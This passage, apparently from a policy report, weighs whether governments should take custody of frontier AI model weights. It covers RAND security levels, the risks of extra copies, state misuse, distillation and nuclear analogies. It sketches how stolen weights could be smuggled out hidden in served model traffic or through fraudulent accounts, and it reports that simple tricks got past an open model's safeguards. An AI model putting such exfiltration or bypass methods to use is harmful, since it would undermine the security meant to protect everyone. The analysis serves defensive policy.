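For a rough comparison, suppose four AI companies have each guarded frontier weights for four years, or 16 company-years in total. If they too would have noticed every theft, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.19 thefts a year at each company, or about one every five years. If they would have noticed only a quarter of thefts, the limit rises to 0.75 a year, or three every four years. We can learn very little about the companies' security from a record compatible with that many thefts.

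The attackers were different as well. Soviet intelligence spent years recruiting people in the Manhattan Project, and the NSA and CIA are permanent targets of the world's best spies. AI companies have held files of comparable value for only a few years. Their clean record on closed weights might mean that their security is good, that the strongest attackers have only recently begun to try, or that thieves have succeeded without anyone noticing.

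The attackers differed more than the causes did. Fuchs, Schulte, Williams and Ding all worked for or alongside the organisations they stole from, and all had legitimate access. Neither the CIA nor Google had checks that would have stopped an employee from copying files in an unusual way. In the cases involving information, it is hard to find a type of mistake that companies made and government agencies avoided.

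A weight file is stored and copied like the hacking tools that the NSA and CIA lost, so those losses are better evidence of how a government would guard weights than its success in guarding warheads is.

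## Would state custody make theft less likely? The argument premise by premise

Past thefts do not show that governments guard files better than companies do. Supporters of state custody therefore need some other reason to expect a government to do better with AI weights. The best one is that the most dangerous thieves are themselves governments. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The most capable foreign intelligence services can defeat the security that AI companies have now or will pay for.
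2. The state has protections against those services that companies lack, and it can use them fully only on weights that it holds.
3. Moving the weights into state custody closes more routes to theft than it opens.
4. The state will not misuse the weights itself.

This holds if companies face an attacker they cannot stop alone and the state has something that would help, even if governments are not generally careful.

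### Can companies stop a foreign intelligence service?

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the top few states. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. RAND set the requirements after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
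|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
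| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use; eight independent layers |

If an intelligence service had a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer of security, and the layers were independent, it would get through two layers 25 percent of the time, four about 6 percent of the time and eight about 0.4 percent of the time. Real layers are rarely this independent, because one corrupt administrator may be able to switch off several.

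RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is more ambitious. It aims for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it. The think tank IFP has proposed a national sprint towards the same level.

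Some of these experts have a financial interest in the subject. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and it discloses that its recommendations could bring business to Irregular.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Another summary, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), puts both below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the security of frontier AI companies in general as "broadly equivalent" to SL3.

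Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Outsiders could miss defences that a company keeps secret, but they could also miss weaknesses. Anthropic's own account is also similar to RAND's. Its risk report of August 2026, as Faisal describes it, treated sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers and that it was investing heavily in becoming able to do so.

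Much weaker attackers have also had some success. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. A company's weights should have protection beyond what these researchers got through, but there were only three of them, and a top intelligence service can assign a thousand people.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. This was unauthorised use, and nobody took any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access route stayed open for several weeks, although Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

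The companies' future spending on security is harder to predict. Gekker and colleagues expect them to spend too little, because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost a company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and a new facility would cut the chance of theft by five percentage points. The facility is then worth $100 million to the company and $2.6 billion to society. If it costs $500 million, the company has no commercial reason to build it.

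This is a good argument for government action, but the government could fund or require the facility without holding the weights. Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

Companies may also have less commercial reason to keep their models connected to the internet. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* predicts that the value of frontier models will increasingly come from doing AI research inside the company, more than from serving customers. A company loses much less revenue by disconnecting a model that has no outside users.

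The experts RAND interviewed disagreed deeply about the top two security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Neither view helps the case for state custody. If SL3 is enough, companies are nearly there already, and if nothing is enough, the same attackers would get into a government site too. The argument works only if leading states' intelligence services can defeat a company's security but not a government's. That seems plausible, but it is a narrower claim than "companies are vulnerable", and there is much less evidence for it.

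### What the state has, and what it can lend

According to Gekker and colleagues, SL5 requires some powers that only a government has, such as running classified sites and providing counterintelligence against foreign spies. If they are right, companies cannot reach SL5 alone. But the government would not necessarily have to hold the weights, since it could provide most of these protections to a private holder.

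| Protection | Can a private holder have it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | Yes, if the government sponsors them | Investigations are slow, and wider use may need a new law |
| Counterintelligence | Yes | The company must share information about its staff |
| Classified threat reports | Yes, through employees with clearances | Agencies withhold what could expose their sources |
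| Tests by government hackers | Yes | Agencies may not risk their best tools |
| Criminal law | Yes, automatically | Foreign intelligence officers are usually out of reach, whoever holds the weights |
| Guarded federal sites | Partly | If federal staff control every exit, the state already has custody |

A company acting alone can only approximate a government security clearance. Government investigators can examine a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and anyone who lies to them can face legal consequences as well as losing the job. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposes an imitation called a "Private SF-86", after the government's clearance form, which relies on sources that a private employer may lawfully consult. The company would also interview candidates for the most sensitive jobs, along with their references, and rescreen the people closest to the weights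 every 13 months. The draft calls this the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but leaves open whether it is strong enough.

The government could fill the gap by extending its own clearances to AI company staff. Gekker and colleagues also suggest a narrower investigation that would not lead to a formal clearance and might cover only links to foreign intelligence services. Nuclear law already requires official approval for some people at private plants, so there is a precedent for government vetting at private companies.

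Better vetting could delay hiring and exclude good researchers under either arrangement. AI Frontiers reports that a standard government background check can take months or even years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers come originally from China. Investigators might be unable to clear many of them. These problems would be greatest if the state brought a whole laboratory inside its security perimeter, and much smaller if the checks covered only the few people who can copy the weights.

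Agencies already share some threat information with companies whose weights they do not hold. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes one example, their September 2026 warning about Chinese distillation. A public warning cannot include everything the agencies know. To receive a warning about a particular spy or a secret software flaw, a company needs employees who may lawfully see it.

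The argument for state custody is stronger when it comes to testing. Government hackers can attack a site in ways that private testers cannot, and Gekker and colleagues want them to test AI companies this way. But a company that watches the attack learns something about the agency's secret methods, and so does anyone spying on the company. The agency might therefore hold back its best tools. In its own building, it could use them, see what failed and fix it without telling outsiders. This advantage would be smaller if a contractor ran the building.

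Guarded sites are the hardest protection for the state to lend without also taking custody. Gekker and colleagues see the Department of Energy's laboratories as a natural place to start, because they already protect nuclear material and Restricted Data. A company could rent space in one and bring its own engineers. But if federal staff controlled every way out, the state would have custody under the "act of force" test, regardless of how the arrangement was described in the lease.

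The state might also be freer to put security first. At SL5, RAND expects a custodian to leave a critical fault unrepaired if the repair means connecting an outside device to the isolated network. A company that loses revenue every hour the fault persists will find this difficult. A government research site has no customers, but it does have deadlines and rivals. The CIA unit that lost its hacking tools in 2016 had prioritized building new tools over protecting those it had. An inspector with the power to shut down a company's system might do as much good as state custody. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes independent examiners inside AI companies, and compares them to the Pentagon staff who work in weapons contractors' factories.

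The state has protections that companies lack, but most of them do not depend on custody. Custody probably adds only harsher testing, control of the exits and some freedom from commercial pressure. These could matter a great deal against the best intelligence services, but nobody has measured how much.

### A second copy is a second target

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. One is to find an additional copy with weaker protection, which can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. If state custody means the government gets a copy while the company keeps its own, a thief can target whichever is less protected.

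The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that Anthropic had already brought its Claude models into classified government environments by early 2026. A classified network cut off from the internet presumably needs its own copy of the weights, so the government may already be guarding copies of some frontier weights in addition to those the company guards.

Let $c$ be the yearly chance that someone steals the company's copy and $s$ the chance for the state's copy. If the two are independent, the chance of losing at least one is

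$$P = 1-(1-c)(1-s)$$

Nobody knows the real values. For illustration, take 10 percent for the company and 3 percent for the state, which assumes that the state is much the better guard. With both copies in existence,

$$P = 1-(0.90 \times 0.97) = 12.7\%$$

The weights are now less safe than they were with the company alone, even though the new copy is in much better hands. The state could make up for this by using its expertise to protect the company's copy as well. To leave the weights safer than before, it would have to reduce the company's risk from $c$ to some lower value $c'$ such that

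$$c' < \frac{c-s}{1-s} = \frac{0.07}{0.97} \approx 7.2\%$$

| Who holds a copy | Company's risk | State's risk | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company only | 10% | – | 10% |
| State only | – | 3% | 3% |
| Both | 10% | 3% | 12.7% |
| Both, with state help for the company | 7.2% | 3% | 10% |
| Both, with more state help | 5% | 3% | 7.9% |
| Company only, with the same help | 5% | – | 5% |

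The last two rows matter most. If state help can cut the company's risk to 5 percent and the company keeps its copy either way, the weights are safer when the government helps without taking its own copy. Taking a second copy reduces the risk of theft only if the government would refuse to help without one. A government might have other reasons to want a copy, such as using the model on secret networks, but it should weigh the extra risk of theft against the benefit of that use.

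The two risks may not be independent. For example, both sites might use the same chips, so one hidden flaw would expose both. If thieves took the state's copy only in years when they also took the company's, the combined risk would be 10 percent. If they never took both in the same year, it would be 13 percent. In every case, the combined risk is at least as high as the company's alone, because an extra copy does not protect the original.

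Moving the only copy is much more attractive, since it cuts the risk from 10 to 3 percent. But it is hard to be sure that only one copy exists, because training, compression and automatic backups all create more. Suppose that there is a chance $q$ that the company has overlooked a copy, and that a forgotten copy, which nobody is watching, has a 20 percent yearly chance of theft. The total risk is then

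$$P = 1-(1-0.03)(1-0.2q) \approx 0.03+0.194q$$

This stays below the original 10 percent as long as $q$ is under about 36 percent. That is a comfortable margin, but the comparison is with a company that gets no state help. If such help could have cut the company's own risk to 5 percent, state custody would make theft less likely only if $q$ were under about 10 percent.

A company that serves the public also needs copies of the weights in the data centres where it runs the model for customers. The state could take custody of those too, but it would then be running a large commercial service. If the state guarded only a master copy and left the rest with the company, there would be one more copy than before.

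Even a secure transfer to the state gives new people access to the weights. If ten officials gain access while ten company engineers keep theirs, the number of people with access doubles. Under the earlier assumption that each person has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt rises from 0.4 to about 1.7 percent. For state custody to make theft less likely, the state's better vetting would have to outweigh this increase, or the engineers would have to lose their access.

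Putting several companies' models at one site can also reduce the average number stolen while making it more likely that all of them are stolen together. If four companies each have a 10 percent yearly chance of losing a model, they lose 0.4 models a year on average. A single state site with a 3 percent yearly chance of losing all four loses 0.12 on average, but the chance of losing all four in the same year rises from 0.01 to 3 percent. The state site is clearly better if the first stolen model gives a rival most of what it needs, because losing the other three then hardly matters. But if the government is relying on some American models staying secret so that it can defend against a stolen one, keeping them all at one site is dangerous.

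### When the custodian is the danger

State custody could make both theft and unauthorised use less likely and still leave the public worse off, because a government that controls a model also decides which uses are authorised. Officials could approve a harmful use without breaking the rules of custody.

In early 2026, Anthropic was willing to support lawful national-security work but refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly pushed back, according to The Cairo Review. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who sets the limits on military use, and argues that such disputes make nationalisation more plausible.

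A company that can refuse a government request is a little like the second person in a two-person rule. Officials who want to use its model for mass surveillance have to persuade the company, find another one or force it to comply, and any of these may attract attention. If the government already has the weights in its own building, it can run them without asking. The company might still have a contract that forbids this use, but it would have to find out about the violation and then go to court.

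This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the government needs only one company to agree. If each of four companies independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all four refused would be 41 percent. A company's leaders may also change their minds when a large contract is at stake. And a company probably could not forcibly stop its own government from taking its weights. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, and it warns that security is significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services act against organisations on their own soil. So a company's power to refuse depends on the government's respect for the law.

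Those who favour state control reply that nobody elected the heads of AI companies. A government answers to courts, legislators and voters, while a chief executive answers mainly to a board and investors. On this view, a company that vetoes a lawful military programme is making defence policy without any right to. Private custody also provides no second party to stop a company that wants to misuse its own model.

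The reply is strongest when the public can see what the government is doing. An American appeals court ruled in 2015 that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was unlawful, but the programme had run for years, and the public learned of it only because Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. Without the leak, the courts might never have had the chance to restrain the government. A model running on a classified network would be at least as easy to hide as that programme. The accountability of elected governments is also less reassuring when one official can give the order alone, as the President can with nuclear weapons.

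A government can restrain a company through laws, inspections and court orders without holding its weights. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model over a suspected way around its safeguards, while Anthropic kept the weights. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify the restriction. But a company can physically deny the government use of a model only while the government has no copy of its own. If each is supposed to check the other, private custody under public law seems to preserve both checks better than state custody does. Splitting the key so that neither could run the model alone would also preserve them.

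Adam Thierer makes a broader case against government ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the history of state control over communications technology shows dangers to competition, speech and freedom, and he prefers taxes and general regulation. Much of his argument concerns who decides which systems get built and how people may use them. It applies less to a government that only guards the weights while the company still chooses its products and customers, though the worry is that such a government would go on to take control of those choices too.

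### What the conclusion rests on

Whether state custody reduces theft depends on whether a well-run government site would be more secure than a company with government help. A government able to run such a site could also help the company, but the usual comparison is with the company's present security. In the illustration, the chance of theft is 10 percent with the company's present security and 3 percent at the government site. If government help brought the company's figure down to 5 percent, custody itself would account for only two of the seven percentage points. If it brought the figure down to 3 percent, custody would add nothing.

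The weakness of company security is the best-supported premise, and it would be dangerous to ignore it while arguing about custody. Whether custody would make theft less likely depends mainly on how much protection the state can lend and whether the state's copies would replace the company's. There is little evidence on how much protection the state can lend, and if the company keeps its copies, custody could make theft more likely. The risk of misuse does not change the chance of theft, but it could outweigh a real gain in security.

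Better evidence could be gathered on most of this. Government hackers could attack a company that claims to have reached SL4, using the methods they would use against a foreign target. If they repeatedly failed to get the weights, the case for custody would lose its starting premise. A confirmed theft by a foreign state would strengthen the case.

The same team could test what custody adds by attacking a government site and a private site given clearances, threat reports and federal guards. Similar results would favour lending companies this support over taking custody of their models. If the private site did much worse, and more money and stricter rules did not help, the state would have a strong claim to hold the most dangerous models. The team would have to use its best tools on both sites, which agencies may be unwilling to allow.

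An audit could establish how many copies of a model exist and whether the company can find and delete the ones it does not need. A company that cannot list every copy should not promise to hand over the only copy, and it has a security problem regardless of who takes custody.

Misuse is harder to test in advance, because a government may behave well for years and then change, but the rules are easier to examine. A law that let the state hold weights but required outside permission for each new kind of use, with records that a court and Congress could read, would answer part of the objection. The objection would be stronger if the agency holding the weights could approve new uses itself.

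## Differences that custody rules cannot remove

Tests and audits could settle part of the argument over custody, but they would not remove three differences between AI models and the bomb in 1946. People use AI models all day, rivals can get similar models without stealing anything, and private companies built the technology.

### Serving a model to the public

A warhead can do its job while it sits in a bunker, but a commercial model has to run. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes training as a large expense that comes once per model generation, while serving a model costs money for as long as people use it.

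Suppose a billion people each receive 1,000 tokens a day, and a token is about four bytes of text. The outgoing traffic is then

$$10^9 \times 1{,}000 \times 4\ \text{bytes} = 4\ \text{TB per day}$$

If a model's answers total about four terabytes a day, its data center sends out twice the size of a two-terabyte weight file every day. A cap of 100 gigabytes a month on outgoing data would force a thief to take 20 months to copy the file, but the custodian would have to raise that cap about 1,200-fold to let the answers out.

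Some weight files are bigger than two terabytes. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that one Chinese open-weight model has three trillion weights. These take up six terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.5 terabytes at four bits each. A day's answers would still be well over twice the size of the four-bit file.

Customers would notice if a thief took over all this traffic, but a thief who hid stolen data in 1 percent of it could send out 40 gigabytes a day. At that rate, the two-terabyte file would take 50 days to send, and a version compressed to half a terabyte would take less than two weeks.

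The custodian could make this much harder with a separate device that limits the length of each reply. A thief who controlled the server would then have to disguise the weights as answers and send them to accounts the thief also controlled. Getting accounts is not difficult. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent ones. If each account could receive only 1,000 tokens a day, that many accounts would need 57 years to collect two terabytes. But a customer who uses a model to write software might want a million tokens a day, and with that allowance the same accounts would finish in three weeks.

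Serving the public also takes many copies of the weights. A trillion tokens a day is about 11.6 million a second. If a group of chips holding one full copy produced 10,000 tokens a second, the service would need about 1,160 groups on average and more at busy times. Each group holds decrypted weights, and a flaw in the design of the secure chips would expose every copy at once.

A single guarded site might not have enough machines to serve a popular model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A state custodian with the same problem would have to add sites or turn customers away.

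The state could disconnect the model and store it, which would be far safer than running it. But a stored model brings in no money to help pay for the next one, and nobody can use it to find flaws in their software.

The comparison with stored weapons works better for models that a company has not yet released. These models have no customers, and they are the ones a thief would most want. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they found the cryptographic weaknesses that worried the government. Researchers can work with such a model inside an isolated building, and if only their results need to leave, a low cap on outgoing data is practical.

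Some of this protection could continue after release. As Anthropic notes, AI companies routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their larger ones. A company could put the smaller model on its public servers and keep the larger one isolated, so a thief who broke into the public servers would get the weaker model. This arrangement would be hard to keep up if a competitor offered its best model to everyone.

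### What rivals can get without stealing

Thieves have little reason to steal a model if an equally good one is free to download. The benefit of custody therefore depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. As of 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, but the leading open model's lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better one.

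The result also depends on the ability being tested. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Two government bodies, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks. CAISI reported its results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

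| Source | What it measured | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

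Three months is probably a low estimate of the lead that custody would protect. The longer lag on private tests suggests that some developers train their models to do well on the public ones. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which custody would also cover.

If open-weight models catch up after $L$ months, and a thief gets the weights $t$ months after the model is finished, the thief's head start over everyone else is

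$$H = L - t$$

With a cap of 100 gigabytes a month on outgoing data, stealing a half-terabyte file takes five months. If free models trail by three months in general ability, a thief who began on the first day would get the file two months after a comparable free model appeared. In cybersecurity, where free models may trail by six or seven months, the thief would get the file a month or two before a comparable free model appeared.

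Weapons material keeps its value for much longer than model weights do. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stolen stock loses only about 0.14 percent of its plutonium-239 to decay in 50 years. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, observe that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon has enormous political consequences, while the usefulness of an AI model depends on how well it performs. Plutonium stays dangerous for generations, but protecting a set of weights may matter for less than a year. The shorter period makes the job easier but a very expensive system harder to justify.

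Rivals can shorten that period through distillation. They save the target model's answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them, and train their own model to produce the same text. For a question $x$ and an answer made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, the training reduces

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the imitator's model gives to each token of the answer. The sum falls as the original's answers become more likely. The imitator ends up with different weights, possibly in a different architecture, and never needs to see the original file.

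A cap on outgoing data does little to stop this, because answers take up little space. The three developers that Anthropic accused had more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they came to about 64 gigabytes, or 3 percent of a two-terabyte weight file. All of them would have fit within one month's allowance under the 100-gigabyte cap.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a warning about distillation that accused six Chinese companies of the practice. The agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations" that forward requests and hide their origin. They also said that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the end of 2026, is a further-trained version of K3, so it probably owes part of its ability to an American model whose weights, as far as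 anyone knows, never left its developer.

People disagree about how good the imitations are. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes the claim in an April White House memorandum that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic thinks this was true a few months earlier but no longer always is, and gives the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. An imitator also needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on, so distillation is less useful to a terrorist group than to a large company.

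The agencies recommend looking for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies and subtly altering answers to suspected imitators. These measures control who uses the model and how, which custody of the weights does not do.

Custody is still useful despite these differences, because a delay of a few months can be valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, to trusted defenders in April 2026. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, anyone could get similar abilities from GLM-5.3, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in its first week, attackers could have used it when the defenders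 had found almost none of those vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its cautious release worked, but AISI also treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. How much defenders gain depends on how fast they fix the flaws they find. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

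A few months might matter even more if AI progress became much faster. Horowitz and Kahn concede that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could give whoever achieved it a lasting advantage, though they consider this unproven. If it is true, a theft just before the breakthrough could be as serious as the theft of a bomb, and the average lag of earlier models would be of little use in estimating the harm.

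### A state project and a private industry

When Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, no other country had a nuclear weapon and the Army owned almost everything needed to make one. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, contrasts this with AI, where the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all private. He thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise AI development.

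AI engineers also work under different conditions from the bomb scientists. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute describes the "monastic, state-imposed isolation" of the American and Soviet scientists, and attributes much of the recent progress in AI to companies that published their models. An AI engineer who dislikes working at a government site can take what they know to another company or move abroad, while a physicist at Los Alamos could not take the same work to a competitor. If custody drove away enough engineers, it might protect the weights but speed up the loss of the knowledge behind them.

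The Manhattan Project employed many foreigners, including European refugees and members of a British mission, but they knew they were joining a wartime project with strict rules, whereas the foreign engineers at AI companies took ordinary jobs.

Investors complicate matters further. Grogan puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $13 billion and Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with chips and data centres, so a government that wanted every copy of Anthropic's weights would have to deal with Amazon too. Some investors are foreign, such as the Japanese company SoftBank, which has invested heavily in OpenAI. The 1954 Act let the Commission refuse a licence to a company under foreign control, but a minority shareholder might have influence without control.

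Much more money is also at stake than in 1946. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Grogan. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or a few tens of billions in today's money. A government could guard a company's weights without buying the whole company, but the owner would probably want compensation for lost business if its main asset moved into a government building.

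Private companies may also resist. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, and the company went to court the following month. Grogan sees the designation as part of the government's return to its old role as gatekeeper of strategic technology. He also argues that open-weight models suit governments, because a government with its own copy does not need a company's permission.

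If so, a government that mainly wants independence from AI companies can download an open model and leave the closed ones with the companies, though its model would be some months out of date. Grogan's statement that open models "have reached frontier performance" is hard to reconcile with the later estimates of the lag.

State custody is slower and more expensive to establish when a private company developed the weights, but their origin doesn't make them easier to steal once the file is in a guarded building. The nuclear programme also relied on companies, including DuPont, which built the plutonium works at Hanford during the Second World War. The government could avoid a fight over existing models by paying for a new one and keeping it in custody from the first day of training, but it would still have to hire people whom AI companies pay extremely well.

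Foreign competition is harder to address. In 1946, a law controlling American plutonium covered all the separated plutonium that mattered. An American law on weights would not apply to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, so even perfect custody would only preserve a lead over them.

### Whether the comparison is worth making

Hatz disagrees with scholars who think differences like these are a reason to stop comparing AI with nuclear weapons. She reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and found that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being alike.

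Some of the reviewed works borrow nuclear concepts. *Superintelligence Strategy* adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Other works examine failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the reviewed works concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Others cite the boldness of such plans to argue that governments should consider equally ambitious ones for AI.

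Hatz argues that critics who merely list differences overlook these uses, and that a difference can itself be instructive. If a nuclear policy succeeded because of a property that AI lacks, it is useful to know that before copying the policy. In one of her examples, Sastry and colleagues apply the logic of uranium controls to computer chips, but warn that a developer could undermine such controls by releasing trained weights, a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. Material accounting is a similar case. It works for plutonium because theft reduces the stock, so it misses the copying of a file, which leaves the original in place.

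But her sample probably favours the comparison. She included only works that tried to learn from nuclear history and examined a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. People who thought this a waste of time were less likely to write such papers. The review shows that the comparison can be useful, but not how often it misleads people.

Gibbons accepts that the nuclear comparison draws attention to the danger of giving one person too much power, but the subtitle of her article says that nuclear analogies are "steering AI policy off course". One of her examples is a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, which a race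 would not provide.

These examples count against one of the benefits Hatz lists, that nuclear history makes radical proposals respectable. She mostly has international control in mind, but the same history can make a crash programme respectable. Borrowing a particular control, such as a two-person rule, is safer for someone designing custody rules than borrowing the Manhattan Project as a whole, because the project's purpose was to build a weapon as fast as possible.

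Horowitz and Kahn reject the non-proliferation model, the system of treaties, inspections and export controls meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They describe it as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can do without. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. They argue that nothing in AI does, because people smuggle advanced chips, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. They prefer to build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

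Besides listing differences, they identify the condition that made a nuclear policy work and argue that AI does not meet it, as Hatz recommends. The two sides disagree less about method than about whether an argument that rejects the comparison should still be called an "analogy".

Horowitz and Kahn's argument is strong against a plan to keep other countries from getting AI, but much weaker against custody of a particular model. A company can keep others from getting its own weights even if nobody can keep them from getting AI in general. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up, and that the important question is how to use that time. Guarding weights could also give a country time, and the same question would apply.

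Nuclear history is also a limited guide to detection. The Modern War Institute article recounts how Washington learned that its monopoly was over when American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Running a stolen model produces no fallout, so a government that lost its weights might keep planning around a lead it no longer had.

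LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks for it. Custody rules are domestic, so they avoid many of the objections to treaties and inspectors. But there is only one American nuclear programme to learn from, so nobody can test whether more plutonium would have gone missing if it had been in private hands from 1946. Hatz notes that the whole field has this problem.

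## Arrangements between private control and state ownership

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its AI models worldwide, although the government neither owned nor guarded the weights. The table shows who holds title, custody and control of use under the main arrangements that the United States has tried or that people have proposed.

| Arrangement | Where it stands | Title | Custody | Control of use |
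|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review before release | US policy since June 2026 | Company | Company | Company, after consulting officials |
| Export controls on a model | In force for 18 days in 2026 | Company | Company | The state can forbid some or all use |
| Copy at a government laboratory | At Los Alamos since 2025 | Company | Company and state each hold a copy | Shared |
| Duty to hand over weights on request | Senate bill | Company | Company, and also the state if it asks | Company, if it complies |
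| State shareholding | Proposal | Company | Company | Company, with the state voting as a shareholder |
| Licensed private custody | Proposal | Company | Company, under state rules | Company, within the licence |
| Government site for the most dangerous models | Proposal | Either | Contractor working for the state | Depends on the contract |
| Full nationalisation | Proposal | State | State | State |

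### Control of use without custody

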